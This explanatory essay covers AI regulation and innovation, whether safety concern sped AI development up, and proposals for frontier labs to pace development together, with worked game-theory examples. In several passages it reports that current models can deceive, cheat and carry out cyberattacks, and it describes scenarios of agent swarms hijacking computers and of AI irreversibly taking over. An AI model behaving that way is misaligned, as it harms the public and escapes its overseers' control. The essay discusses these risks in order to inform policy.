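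His evidence on the second assumption is also mixed. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, which undermines the claim that American companies face unregulated competitors. Under those rules, Baidu's ERNIE-Bot waited roughly six months for a mandatory security assessment. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once officials had standardised the documents. Clear procedures evidently reduced the delay, but the rules had caused it. Abiri concedes that bad regulation can be costly, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law that added over $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

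### Whether uncertainty does more harm than rules

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, who work on technology policy at New York University, take a more moderate position. They find that studies of regulation's effect on innovation have mixed results, while studies of regulatory uncertainty consistently find that it discourages or delays investment. In medical technology, for instance, the first company to introduce a new category of device spends about a third longer in the American approval process than the companies that follow, but the gap narrows when regulators publish objective guidance.

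The argument for clear rules can also count against deregulation. In late 2025, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen think this may disrupt innovation, because companies must now guess which laws will survive.

However, much of the evidence comes from outside AI. Abiri cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth in the digital asset market. It is also hard to separate the harm of uncertainty from the harm of rules, because firms are usually uncertain about an enacted or proposed rule. And a clear policy can be anything from a total ban to a promise never to regulate, though few companies would trust that promise to hold after a serious accident.

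The EU's postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties immediately lowered costs for companies whose systems screen job applicants or assess borrowers, because it gave them 16 more months to comply. But to end their uncertainty, the EU also had to settle when the duties would begin, what they would require and who would check compliance.

The Commission had wanted the duties to begin when technical standards were ready, but the EU set fixed dates at the insistence of Parliament and the member states, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Omnibus Talks Lock in Fixed Deadlines*. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and they give companies less reason to obstruct the committees that write the standards, because late standards no longer automatically delay the duties. Meyers and de Streel still fear that the postponement has taught companies that they can benefit from slow work on standards.

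Setting those dates created new uncertainty. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, but the change took effect only on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The original duties would have applied six days later. Negotiators had agreed on the dates in May, so by the summer most firms could guess the outcome. Before then, a cautious company had to keep preparing for a deadline that would probably move. VinciWorks' *The Digital Omnibus isn’t a way to just buy time* reports that one of the AI Act's negotiators had warned of this danger.

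The content of the duties remained unsettled. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, traces the delay in the standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. If the rest arrive well before December 2027, the postponement will have given companies time to prepare for known requirements. Otherwise, companies will again face unsettled requirements and will also wonder whether the EU will move the date a second time.

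The delay did not solve the problem of who would check compliance, either. Before companies can use outside assessors, each country has to appoint authorities to approve those assessors. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), the head of an association of testing companies complained that many countries had missed the August 2025 deadline for these appointments. The EU also gave governments an extra year, until August 2027, to open AI sandboxes, postponing what Eguiluz and colleagues consider one of the law's main benefits for innovators.

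Critics who wanted lighter duties were not satisfied. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels only gained time. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry groups complain deregulation is too slow and digital rights groups complain it goes too far, so further changes are plausible. Postponement therefore clearly reduced immediate costs, but it is much less clear that it reduced uncertainty. That fits the argument of Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, but nobody has yet measured how much investment the remaining uncertainty prevented.

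### How much innovation, or which kind

Some supporters of regulation care more about the kind of innovation than the amount. Eguiluz and colleagues use "innovation" to mean "responsible innovation", which is technology that serves social needs and respects democratic values. By that definition, a law that stops a harmful product does not reduce innovation.

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people without their consent, shows the appeal of this approach. The ban takes effect in December 2026 and will reduce the number of AI products on sale, but few people will see the loss of these apps as a loss of progress.

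Critics can reply that this concedes the slowdown. If a law stops three products out of ten, companies have launched three fewer products, whether or not those products count as innovation. Changing the definition also hides mistakes. If two of the three were harmful but the third would have helped people, lawmakers who count only approved products as innovation will not notice the loss of the third. It would be clearer to say that the law reduced innovation but prevented enough harm to justify the loss.

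A better version of the argument is that rules redirect effort. Carbon prices moved investment from fossil fuels towards cleaner technology, and Meyers and de Streel count this shift as a "narrow" version of the Porter hypothesis. AI rules could similarly move engineers from adding features to making models more reliable. Total innovation would then rise or fall depending on whether the engineers achieve more in their new work than in their old. One risk is that companies that must prove a product safe may favour small improvements, whose effects are easier to predict.

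### From routine products to frontier AI

Some benefits of routine product safety should carry over to frontier AI. Customers dislike models that leak their data or delete their files, so developers have commercial reasons to prevent both. Safety failures can also interrupt development. With better containment, OpenAI might have avoided pausing training after the Hugging Face breach.

The commercial case is weaker for the most serious risks. If criminals used a model to help make a biological weapon, most of the victims would not be the developer's customers, so the benefits of preventing an attack would go mainly to the public. This kind of market failure can justify a rule, but the developer could still be worse off after complying. There is therefore little reason to expect the strong form of the Porter hypothesis to hold here.

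Regulators would also find it harder to learn from experience than aviation authorities, who could study each crash and change the rules for later flights, because some AI failures might be too large to recover from. Eguiluz and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma: people can't foresee a technology's effects early on, and by the time they can, the technology is difficult and expensive to change. They take this as a reason to regulate early and revise the rules often. Yet early rules are also the most likely to lock in a poor testing method. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), but by October the Commission had not even requested technical standards for them. Developers were relying on a code of practice, which does not give them the legal presumption of compliance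 that a harmonised standard would.

Meyers and de Streel add that a rule induces innovation only if companies can see a realistic way to meet it. Carbon prices worked partly because renewable energy was already available and improving. If a law required proof that a highly capable model could never escape human control, and no one knew how to provide it, developers would have to stop or move elsewhere. Some people would support that law anyway because it would slow frontier AI.

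## The view that the safety debate sped AI development up

Some people who fear AI think their own side sped up its development. On this view, warnings about very powerful AI persuaded ambitious people that it was possible, and some of them decided to build it before anyone less careful did.

When people worried about AI safety help start a company, their worry speeds AI up only if the company would otherwise have started later, raised less money or achieved less. Finding such people at the start of each leading company does not prove that.

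### DeepMind's early backers

DeepMind's founders began looking for money in 2010, when few investors took general-purpose AI seriously. Sebastian Mallaby describes their search in *The Infinity Machine*, a history of the company. According to a summary in *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Millicosm, Shane Legg took his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected AI to transform the world. There they met Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who became one of the best-known people warning that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who backed the company.

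The safety community introduced Hassabis to Thiel, but fear does not seem to have motivated Thiel's investment. Hassabis won him over by talking about chess, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023). According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's history, Thiel also liked the investment partly because it was contrarian, and by late 2012 he found the field too expensive and too mainstream to invest more.

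Concern about AI risk motivated Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that he was sceptical of the risk until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky in an airport restaurant in March 2009. He became an early investor in DeepMind and joined its board. He said his aim was to "displace money that doesn't care".

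Tallinn's money sped up DeepMind's growth only to the extent that nobody else would have provided it. DeepMind probably could not have raised some of it elsewhere, since the company struggled for funds until Google bought it in 2014. But Facebook had offered more than Google, so by then large companies wanted AI laboratories for their own reasons.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed making safety "a first-class requirement". These messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn largely from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

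Altman reasoned that if nobody can prevent AI, the only choice left is who builds it, which makes concern about AI a reason to build it. The email is good evidence that this concern was a cause of OpenAI's founding, because he wrote it before OpenAI existed and long before the lawsuit. But he was also seeking Musk's support, so he had a reason to stress what Musk cared about.

Musk's own testimony came 11 years later and is less reliable. He told the jury that OpenAI essentially came out of a discussion in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This account suited his case, which accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission (Fortune, 2026). An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, and the jury sided with Altman (KTVU, *Live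 updates*, 2026). Mallaby offers the less noble motive that Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in 2014 and resented losing it to Google.

The safety mission also helped OpenAI recruit. In February 2016 it was offering new researchers $175,000 a year plus a bonus of about $125,000. One candidate was earning $800,000 at Facebook, and another was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. Anyone who accepted such a pay cut probably cared about the mission, or at least about working with the people it had attracted. But commercial demand for AI researchers was already intense, as the rival salaries show, and a researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI does not add to the number of people working on AI.

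An employee's move from one AI lab to another can still make both labs work harder. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was planning "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Hassabis had hoped to make AI safer by gathering the best developers in a single team. The founding of OpenAI, partly in the name of safety, ended that hope.

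### The departure that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the group had believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end, and that the models also needed something besides scale. According to *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI*, a summary of an interview, his co-founder Ben Mann said more bluntly that "when push came to shove" the group felt safety was not OpenAI's top priority.

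The founders have a commercial interest in this story, but Semafor's sources also said that the group left partly because of safety. That explains why Anthropic exists but doesn't show whether it sped AI up. Tallinn, who led its first funding round of $124 million, was glad to see a company focused on safety but told Semafor "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed development. Google later invested $300 million, so commercial money was available by 2023. But ChatGPT had transformed the market by then, so Google's investment is weak evidence about what Anthropic could have raised in 2021.

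The most specific evidence of acceleration is the release of ChatGPT. According to Mallaby's history, OpenAI rushed it out in November 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Tallinn said Anthropic was in fact holding back its chatbot, Claude, to work on safety. If Mallaby is right, the mere existence of a cautious competitor hastened the commercial race. But OpenAI already had the model, so the rumour affected its release date, not its capability. The effect on capability would have come later, through the money and competition that ChatGPT attracted.

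### Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) describes the tweet as Altman's retort after a public exchange two months earlier. The tweet was probably a taunt as well as a compliment, because Yudkowsky did not want anyone to build AGI.

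The remark about DeepMind fits Mallaby's account. Altman is a first-hand witness on OpenAI, but in his 2015 proposal to Musk he gave Google as the reason and did not mention Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's writing could have shaped Altman's thinking earlier. Before OpenAI's founding, Altman published two blog posts on the dangers of machine intelligence, both reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. The larger claim, that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up AI development, is impossible to check and hard to believe of someone who did not build the models or pay for them.

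### Learning from human feedback

Safety research may also have sped up AI development by producing a useful technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to behave in ways people prefer. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next words of a text. If a user asks this model a question, it may respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common online.

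To correct this, the developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. A standard formula turns the scores of answers A and B into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, because it might otherwise produce odd answers that score well but nobody wants.

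Paul Christiano began this work at OpenAI in 2017, with Amodei as his manager. He wanted a way to give AI goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. The first experiments taught programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using human feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did. The team then turned to language models, which were too weak to benefit much.

That weakness gave safety researchers a reason to build stronger models. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei says that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up". Another founder adds that OpenAI's safety team did the scaling work partly because forecasts of AI progress would help people take safety seriously. This is strong evidence that safety concerns contributed to GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of ChatGPT. "The whole reason" is probably an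 exaggeration, since Amodei told Fortune that his group also believed in scale itself.

The effect of RLHF itself is more disputed. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano makes a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models sped AI progress up by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. He thinks this work may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He argues that others would have developed RLHF anyway, and that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well.

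A critic disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, calling RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because people had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3.

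OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model. Comparing the two gives only a rough test of how much the reward model helped, because OpenAI may also have changed the data between versions. Christiano considered the improvement real but modest, while another commenter had found the older model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better.

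The two sides' estimates were closer than they first seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks. The critic answered that this money would be three to five times as effective as average AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. Multiplying the two guesses gives 3 to 10 weeks. Christiano was judging his own work and had little data, but the exchange suggests that a product can transform public interest in AI without bringing AGI forward by years.

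### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei now wants the leading companies to slow down together, but he still defends the decision to found one of them. He argues that a responsible company can start a "Race to the Top" by publishing safety techniques that rivals can adopt, using good practices to attract staff whom rivals also want, and publishing analyses of risk that help the public oversee the industry. In his November 2026 essay, he denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

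The strategy works best for the leading company, because rivals pay most attention to it. That attention is also the strategy's main problem, because Amodei concedes that a leader speeds up everyone else. A competitor that studies Anthropic's safety practices will also study its products and try to beat them. His admission is fairly credible because it counts against his company, although it also flatters Anthropic by implying that the company is influential enough to accelerate a whole field.

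Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record "validates the overall strategy". Checking that would require comparing the safety practices rivals adopted because of Anthropic with how much sooner it brought dangerous capabilities, and nobody has measured either. Hassabis, speaking at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), worried instead about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories. Tallinn had lost faith by April 2023. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen, but he told Semafor that "Plan A failed", and he was disappointed that the laboratories he had funded did not sign that spring's letter calling for a pause.

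### Would AI have advanced as fast anyway?

Better chips and commercial demand might have produced the same progress without any of these people. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever came close to this view in a July 2017 email published by OpenAI (2024). He argued that neural networks had always been the right idea and had only needed modern hardware, and that with enough hardware, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". Many of the important ideas also came from people with no particular interest in safety. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and Christiano says OpenAI's Alec Radford developed GPT's training method independently of safety work.

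But hardware alone cannot explain who moved first. In the same email, Sutskever estimated that Google's AI research group, Google Brain, had around 100,000 graphics processors, while OpenAI had 600. Google also had the transformer, yet OpenAI released the first hugely popular chatbot. DeepMind underestimated the value of scale in about 2019 and fell behind for a while. Someone had to bet on large language models, and some of the people who did were worried about safety.

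A participant in *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that market forces would produce AGI "sooner or later" whether or not anyone warned about it. That may be true, but the dispute is about how much the warnings sped up its development.

An early start also does not necessarily bring later progress forward by the same amount. Suppose a pioneer takes four years to build a model, partly because it has to wait for cheaper chips. A rival that starts two years later needs only two and a half years because the chips are already cheap. The pioneer has brought the model forward by six months, not two years. Christiano similarly argues that avoiding RLHF would have slowed progress at first but led to faster progress later. The argument is weaker if the pioneer's own spending made the chips cheaper, because the rival would then have had to wait as well.

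### Records that could settle it

OpenAI's internal messages from the weeks before ChatGPT came out would show whether a rumour about Anthropic determined the release date, and Google's records from the same period would show how close it was to launching its own chatbot. The offers that DeepMind and Anthropic turned down would be the most useful documents on the early investments, because they would show whether Tallinn's money replaced other investors' money or added to it.

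Lawsuits occasionally make such records public. Willison (2026) quotes an email from the Musk trial in which Altman told OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022 that he wanted to release a small model that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it soon, before a competitor released one, and thought that doing so would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Commercial rivalry was therefore already shaping OpenAI's release plans two months before ChatGPT came out, whatever had motivated its founders in 2015.

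## The view that leading AI companies should slow down together

By 2026 many people inside the leading AI companies were arguing that warnings alone would not restrain the companies, because none wanted to slow down while its rivals kept going. They wanted the companies to slow down together, with help from governments. They called this pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

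Their main evidence is how fast AI development was moving after more than three years of public alarm. Dario Amodei blames the recent acceleration on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which can then do the same. Nolan reports that Anthropic published research in June 2026 arguing that its Claude models already wrote most of the code added to the company's codebase. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expected new models every couple of weeks that would make misuse and misalignment significantly more dangerous. His colleague Geoff Penington used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, "and right now I kind of wish it was harder". Mowshowitz quotes both men in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

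Fast progress suggests that the warnings had not slowed development to a pace these employees considered safe, though they may still have had some effect.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Carroll and Penington were explaining why they had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of about 150 words published on 28 July 2026. The signatories argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

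The signatories have not yet asked any company to slow down, whereas the open letter of March 2023 called for a pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed although he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. He thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

The request was modest enough that people with very different views signed the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down for humanity to survive. Another OpenAI employee, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. The statement is therefore good evidence that many staff want the option of slowing down, but weaker evidence that they would agree on when to use it.

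Press reports gave different numbers of signatories because people kept signing. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the launch-day list as *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later, Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported more than 1,290, and Willison recorded 1,324.

| Employer | Signatures on the launch-day list | Rough share of staff | Some senior signatories |
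|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist |

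The shares are rough estimates by Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Trask divided slightly later signature counts by the number of employees on LinkedIn. About 4% of staff at the first three employers had signed. The rest may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the statement. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than the average employee, which matters because they know the most about how fast the models are improving.

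OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. The signatories at those companies were therefore in agreement with their employers. Mowshowitz found that the only leading developer conspicuously absent was SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI.

Some critics thought the statement too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, objected to its opening words, which describe a "dramatically better future" that is "not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin by praising its benefits for commuters. Mowshowitz shares much of Soares's concern but defends the vague wording as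 a compromise needed to get so many important people to sign.

### Why each company races

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. This can happen even when both companies take the danger seriously, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose companies A and B share a market worth 12 units of profit. If they develop AI at the same speed, each gets 6. If one races while the other goes slowly, the racer gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each company that races also makes a serious accident more likely, and this added risk lowers A's and B's expected profits by 3 units each.

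| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A races** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B paces, A gets 6 by pacing or 7 by racing. If B races, A loses 1 by pacing or breaks even by racing. Either way, racing gives A 4 more units of profit, and the added risk takes away only 3. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 0, although both would prefer to pace and get 6 each.

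These companies have already taken the risk of accidents into account, so another warning would change their behavior only if it changed their estimate of that risk. If A came to believe that its own racing would reduce its payoff by 5 units instead of 3, it would slow down regardless of what B did.

A law that fines companies 2 units for racing can also make pacing the better choice for both, if they expect to be caught. Racing is still the better choice if regulators catch 40% of violations, because the average fine is then only 0.8 units, but not if they catch 60%, which raises the average to 1.2 units.

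Verification can help even without a law. Suppose the table shows the payoffs for one quarter, and each company promises to pace for as long as the other does. If A secretly races, and B finds out after one quarter and starts racing too, A gets 7 units over the year instead of the 24 it would get by keeping its promise. If B never finds out, A gets 28. The agreement therefore depends on whether each company can see what the other is doing.

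But if a company could win a permanent lead by racing for one quarter, its rivals' threat to race in response would not deter it. Recursive self-improvement makes such a lead more plausible, which is a good reason to develop ways to verify a slowdown before companies need them.

Finally, a company with a long lead can slow down by itself without losing much, but only until a rival catches up. If A is so far ahead of B that it would keep 10 units of the market even while pacing, racing would bring it little except added risk.

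### Amodei's case for buying time

Amodei's September essay cites the recent acceleration and the Hugging Face breach as two reasons for slowing down. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of AI agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

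Amodei's argument depends on safety researchers having something useful to do with the extra time. He writes that trying to make the models of 2023 safe for the future would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these faults directly. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He does not want to stop training and expects progress "will still seem fast".

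The September plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says some kinds of agreement would need government support for legal reasons.
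3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the evaluators inside each company would become mandatory. The government could block a release or even an internal training run. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", as quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

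The events of that summer make this safeguard look necessary. Nolan reports that the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, with few rules and little transparency. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the blocking power in Amodei's essay as close to a licence to train and calls it the essay's most far-reaching idea.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to make later models more capable. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen. If a company finishes a better model every 60 days, a 90-day wait would require its researchers to work with a model that is one or two generations old, while safety researchers could study the newest one.

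The same waiting period delays a company much less if the company finishes a better model only once a year. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will speed AI up dramatically may accept such a rule, because they expect it to cause little delay.

Amodei's last principle is pacing. In September he considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. By November he preferred to set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh explains that this rewards companies for making models safer, whereas a limit on computing power only slows them down.

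According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can keep stricter laws. Opponents of a state-by-state patchwork want a federal law to replace those laws. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. His chances of getting such a law improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, but a bill would still need Donald Trump's signature.

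### Altman's position

Altman agrees with Amodei about slowing down but has proposed much less enforcement. In July he said that pacing AI as models become more capable was "in everyone's interest". In September he wrote that pacing does not mean stopping and that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*).

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people should keep control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), and that this is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit its capabilities relative to people's. They want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each new capability threshold.

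Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this promise a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh. A duty to prove safety before going further could be strict, but only if someone other than the developer set the thresholds and judged the proof. Parekh notes that OpenAI's essay includes no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. In the two-company example, such a promise does not reduce the temptation to race.

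### The case for pausing first

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, recommends first halting AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, it says American companies should resume, but only as fast as they must to avoid losing.

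The group and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a big difference. Lifland, writing for the project, thinks researchers would need many years to learn with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States cannot make the risk very small by slowing down alone. Amodei answers that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Neither side can prove its estimate, since nobody has yet made a superintelligent system safe.

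The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes several ways the US government could slow AI development. The simplest would be to make companies spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers, which would leave none for training new ones. The project admits that people could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and that companies might stockpile data for later training.

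A looser version would require a company to use, for example, 70% of its computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. To stop companies from disguising ordinary research as safety research, the government would make them publish the results and most of the code, so a company that cheated would be paying for work that its competitors could use for free.

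The government could also forbid companies to use recent models for AI research. The project suggests a minimum age of about nine months, compared with the two or three months in Amodei's proposal.

The last option is a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe, and the government would stop any company that exceeded the limit. In the project's example, AI has a 75% chance of irreversibly taking over if development continues at full speed. Good regulation in the United States alone might reduce this to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China, which the project translates into a limit of roughly 1% a month if there are three frontier companies. By comparison, American aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The project stresses that its numbers are highly uncertain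 examples, but the risk that remains in them is why it would not be satisfied with domestic rules.

When the project published these options in the summer, it considered a limit on risk ideal if the government could make it work. It also warned that companies would press assessors to declare their models safe, and that a government could use subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. By December, Lifland was arguing against Amodei's similar system of thresholds and for a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. A cap is cruder, but auditors can check it more easily.

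### Could companies slow down by themselves?

David Sacks advises frightened companies to simply slow down. In the two-company example, his advice assumes that the threat of liability already makes racing cost a company more than it gains. That may be true when the harm is an ordinary cyberattack, but a company cannot pay for damage greater than everything it owns. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would therefore go uncompensated, which is why Amodei wants regulation as well as liability.

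Companies have taken some steps alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes a 14-day waiting period at Anthropic, which counts against the claim that competition makes all restraint impossible. But a company will accept a two-week delay more readily than one that makes it lose its place in the market.

On 3 September 2026, Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California, who had sponsored state AI safety laws, called on the AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for governments to act. Outsiders would verify compliance, according to a release from the California State Senate.

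The main difficulty is competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. An agreement to hold back better models might look like a cartel, even if its purpose were safety. Penington mentioned this problem when he signed the July statement. The problem strengthens the case for government involvement, but it doesn't justify the companies doing nothing, because they can share safety methods and admit outside evaluators without agreeing to limit output.

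### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Satya Nadella of Microsoft objected to leaving control with a few companies, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies this objection to Anthropic. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, amid talk of a potential $30 trillion market. He questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

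Amodei's November proposals address part of this objection, since a government agency would set the limits and could stop Anthropic's own training runs. But even an impartial agency could accidentally protect the leaders if it allowed every company to improve its models by only a certain amount each year, because the company in front would stay ahead. A limit on only the most capable models would instead make the leader wait while others caught up.

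Amodei's waiting period is closer to the second kind, because it would apply to frontier models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. It would therefore constrain a leader more than a company working with older models. This addresses the worry about entrenchment, but the companies that catch up may be less careful than the leader.

### Investors and companies that disagree

Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration even as the major laboratories agreed on such a critical issue. Investors, for example, have paid for future models as well as current ones, so a company that promises to slow down may struggle to justify its valuation.

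However, companies that slow their research would not necessarily earn less at first. A company that trains fewer models can rent out the computing power or use it to serve customers, and the AI Futures Project built its proposals around that use for this reason. Mowshowitz also expects that moving some staff and computing power to safety work would increase sales, because more customers would adopt the products. Investors might still lose money if the market's long-term growth depends on much better models. But when a limit binds every company, investors need not fear that a rival will take the whole market. OpenAI kept seeking investment while it publicly supported a slower pace.

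Companies that reject a shared limit are a harder problem. Mark Zuckerberg wants each company to choose its own pace, although Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement. If Meta kept racing while the others held back, it would gain the most from their restraint, like the racer in the example. Almost none of Musk's staff signed the statement, so his support in September was encouraging, but admitting inspectors would be a much harder step.

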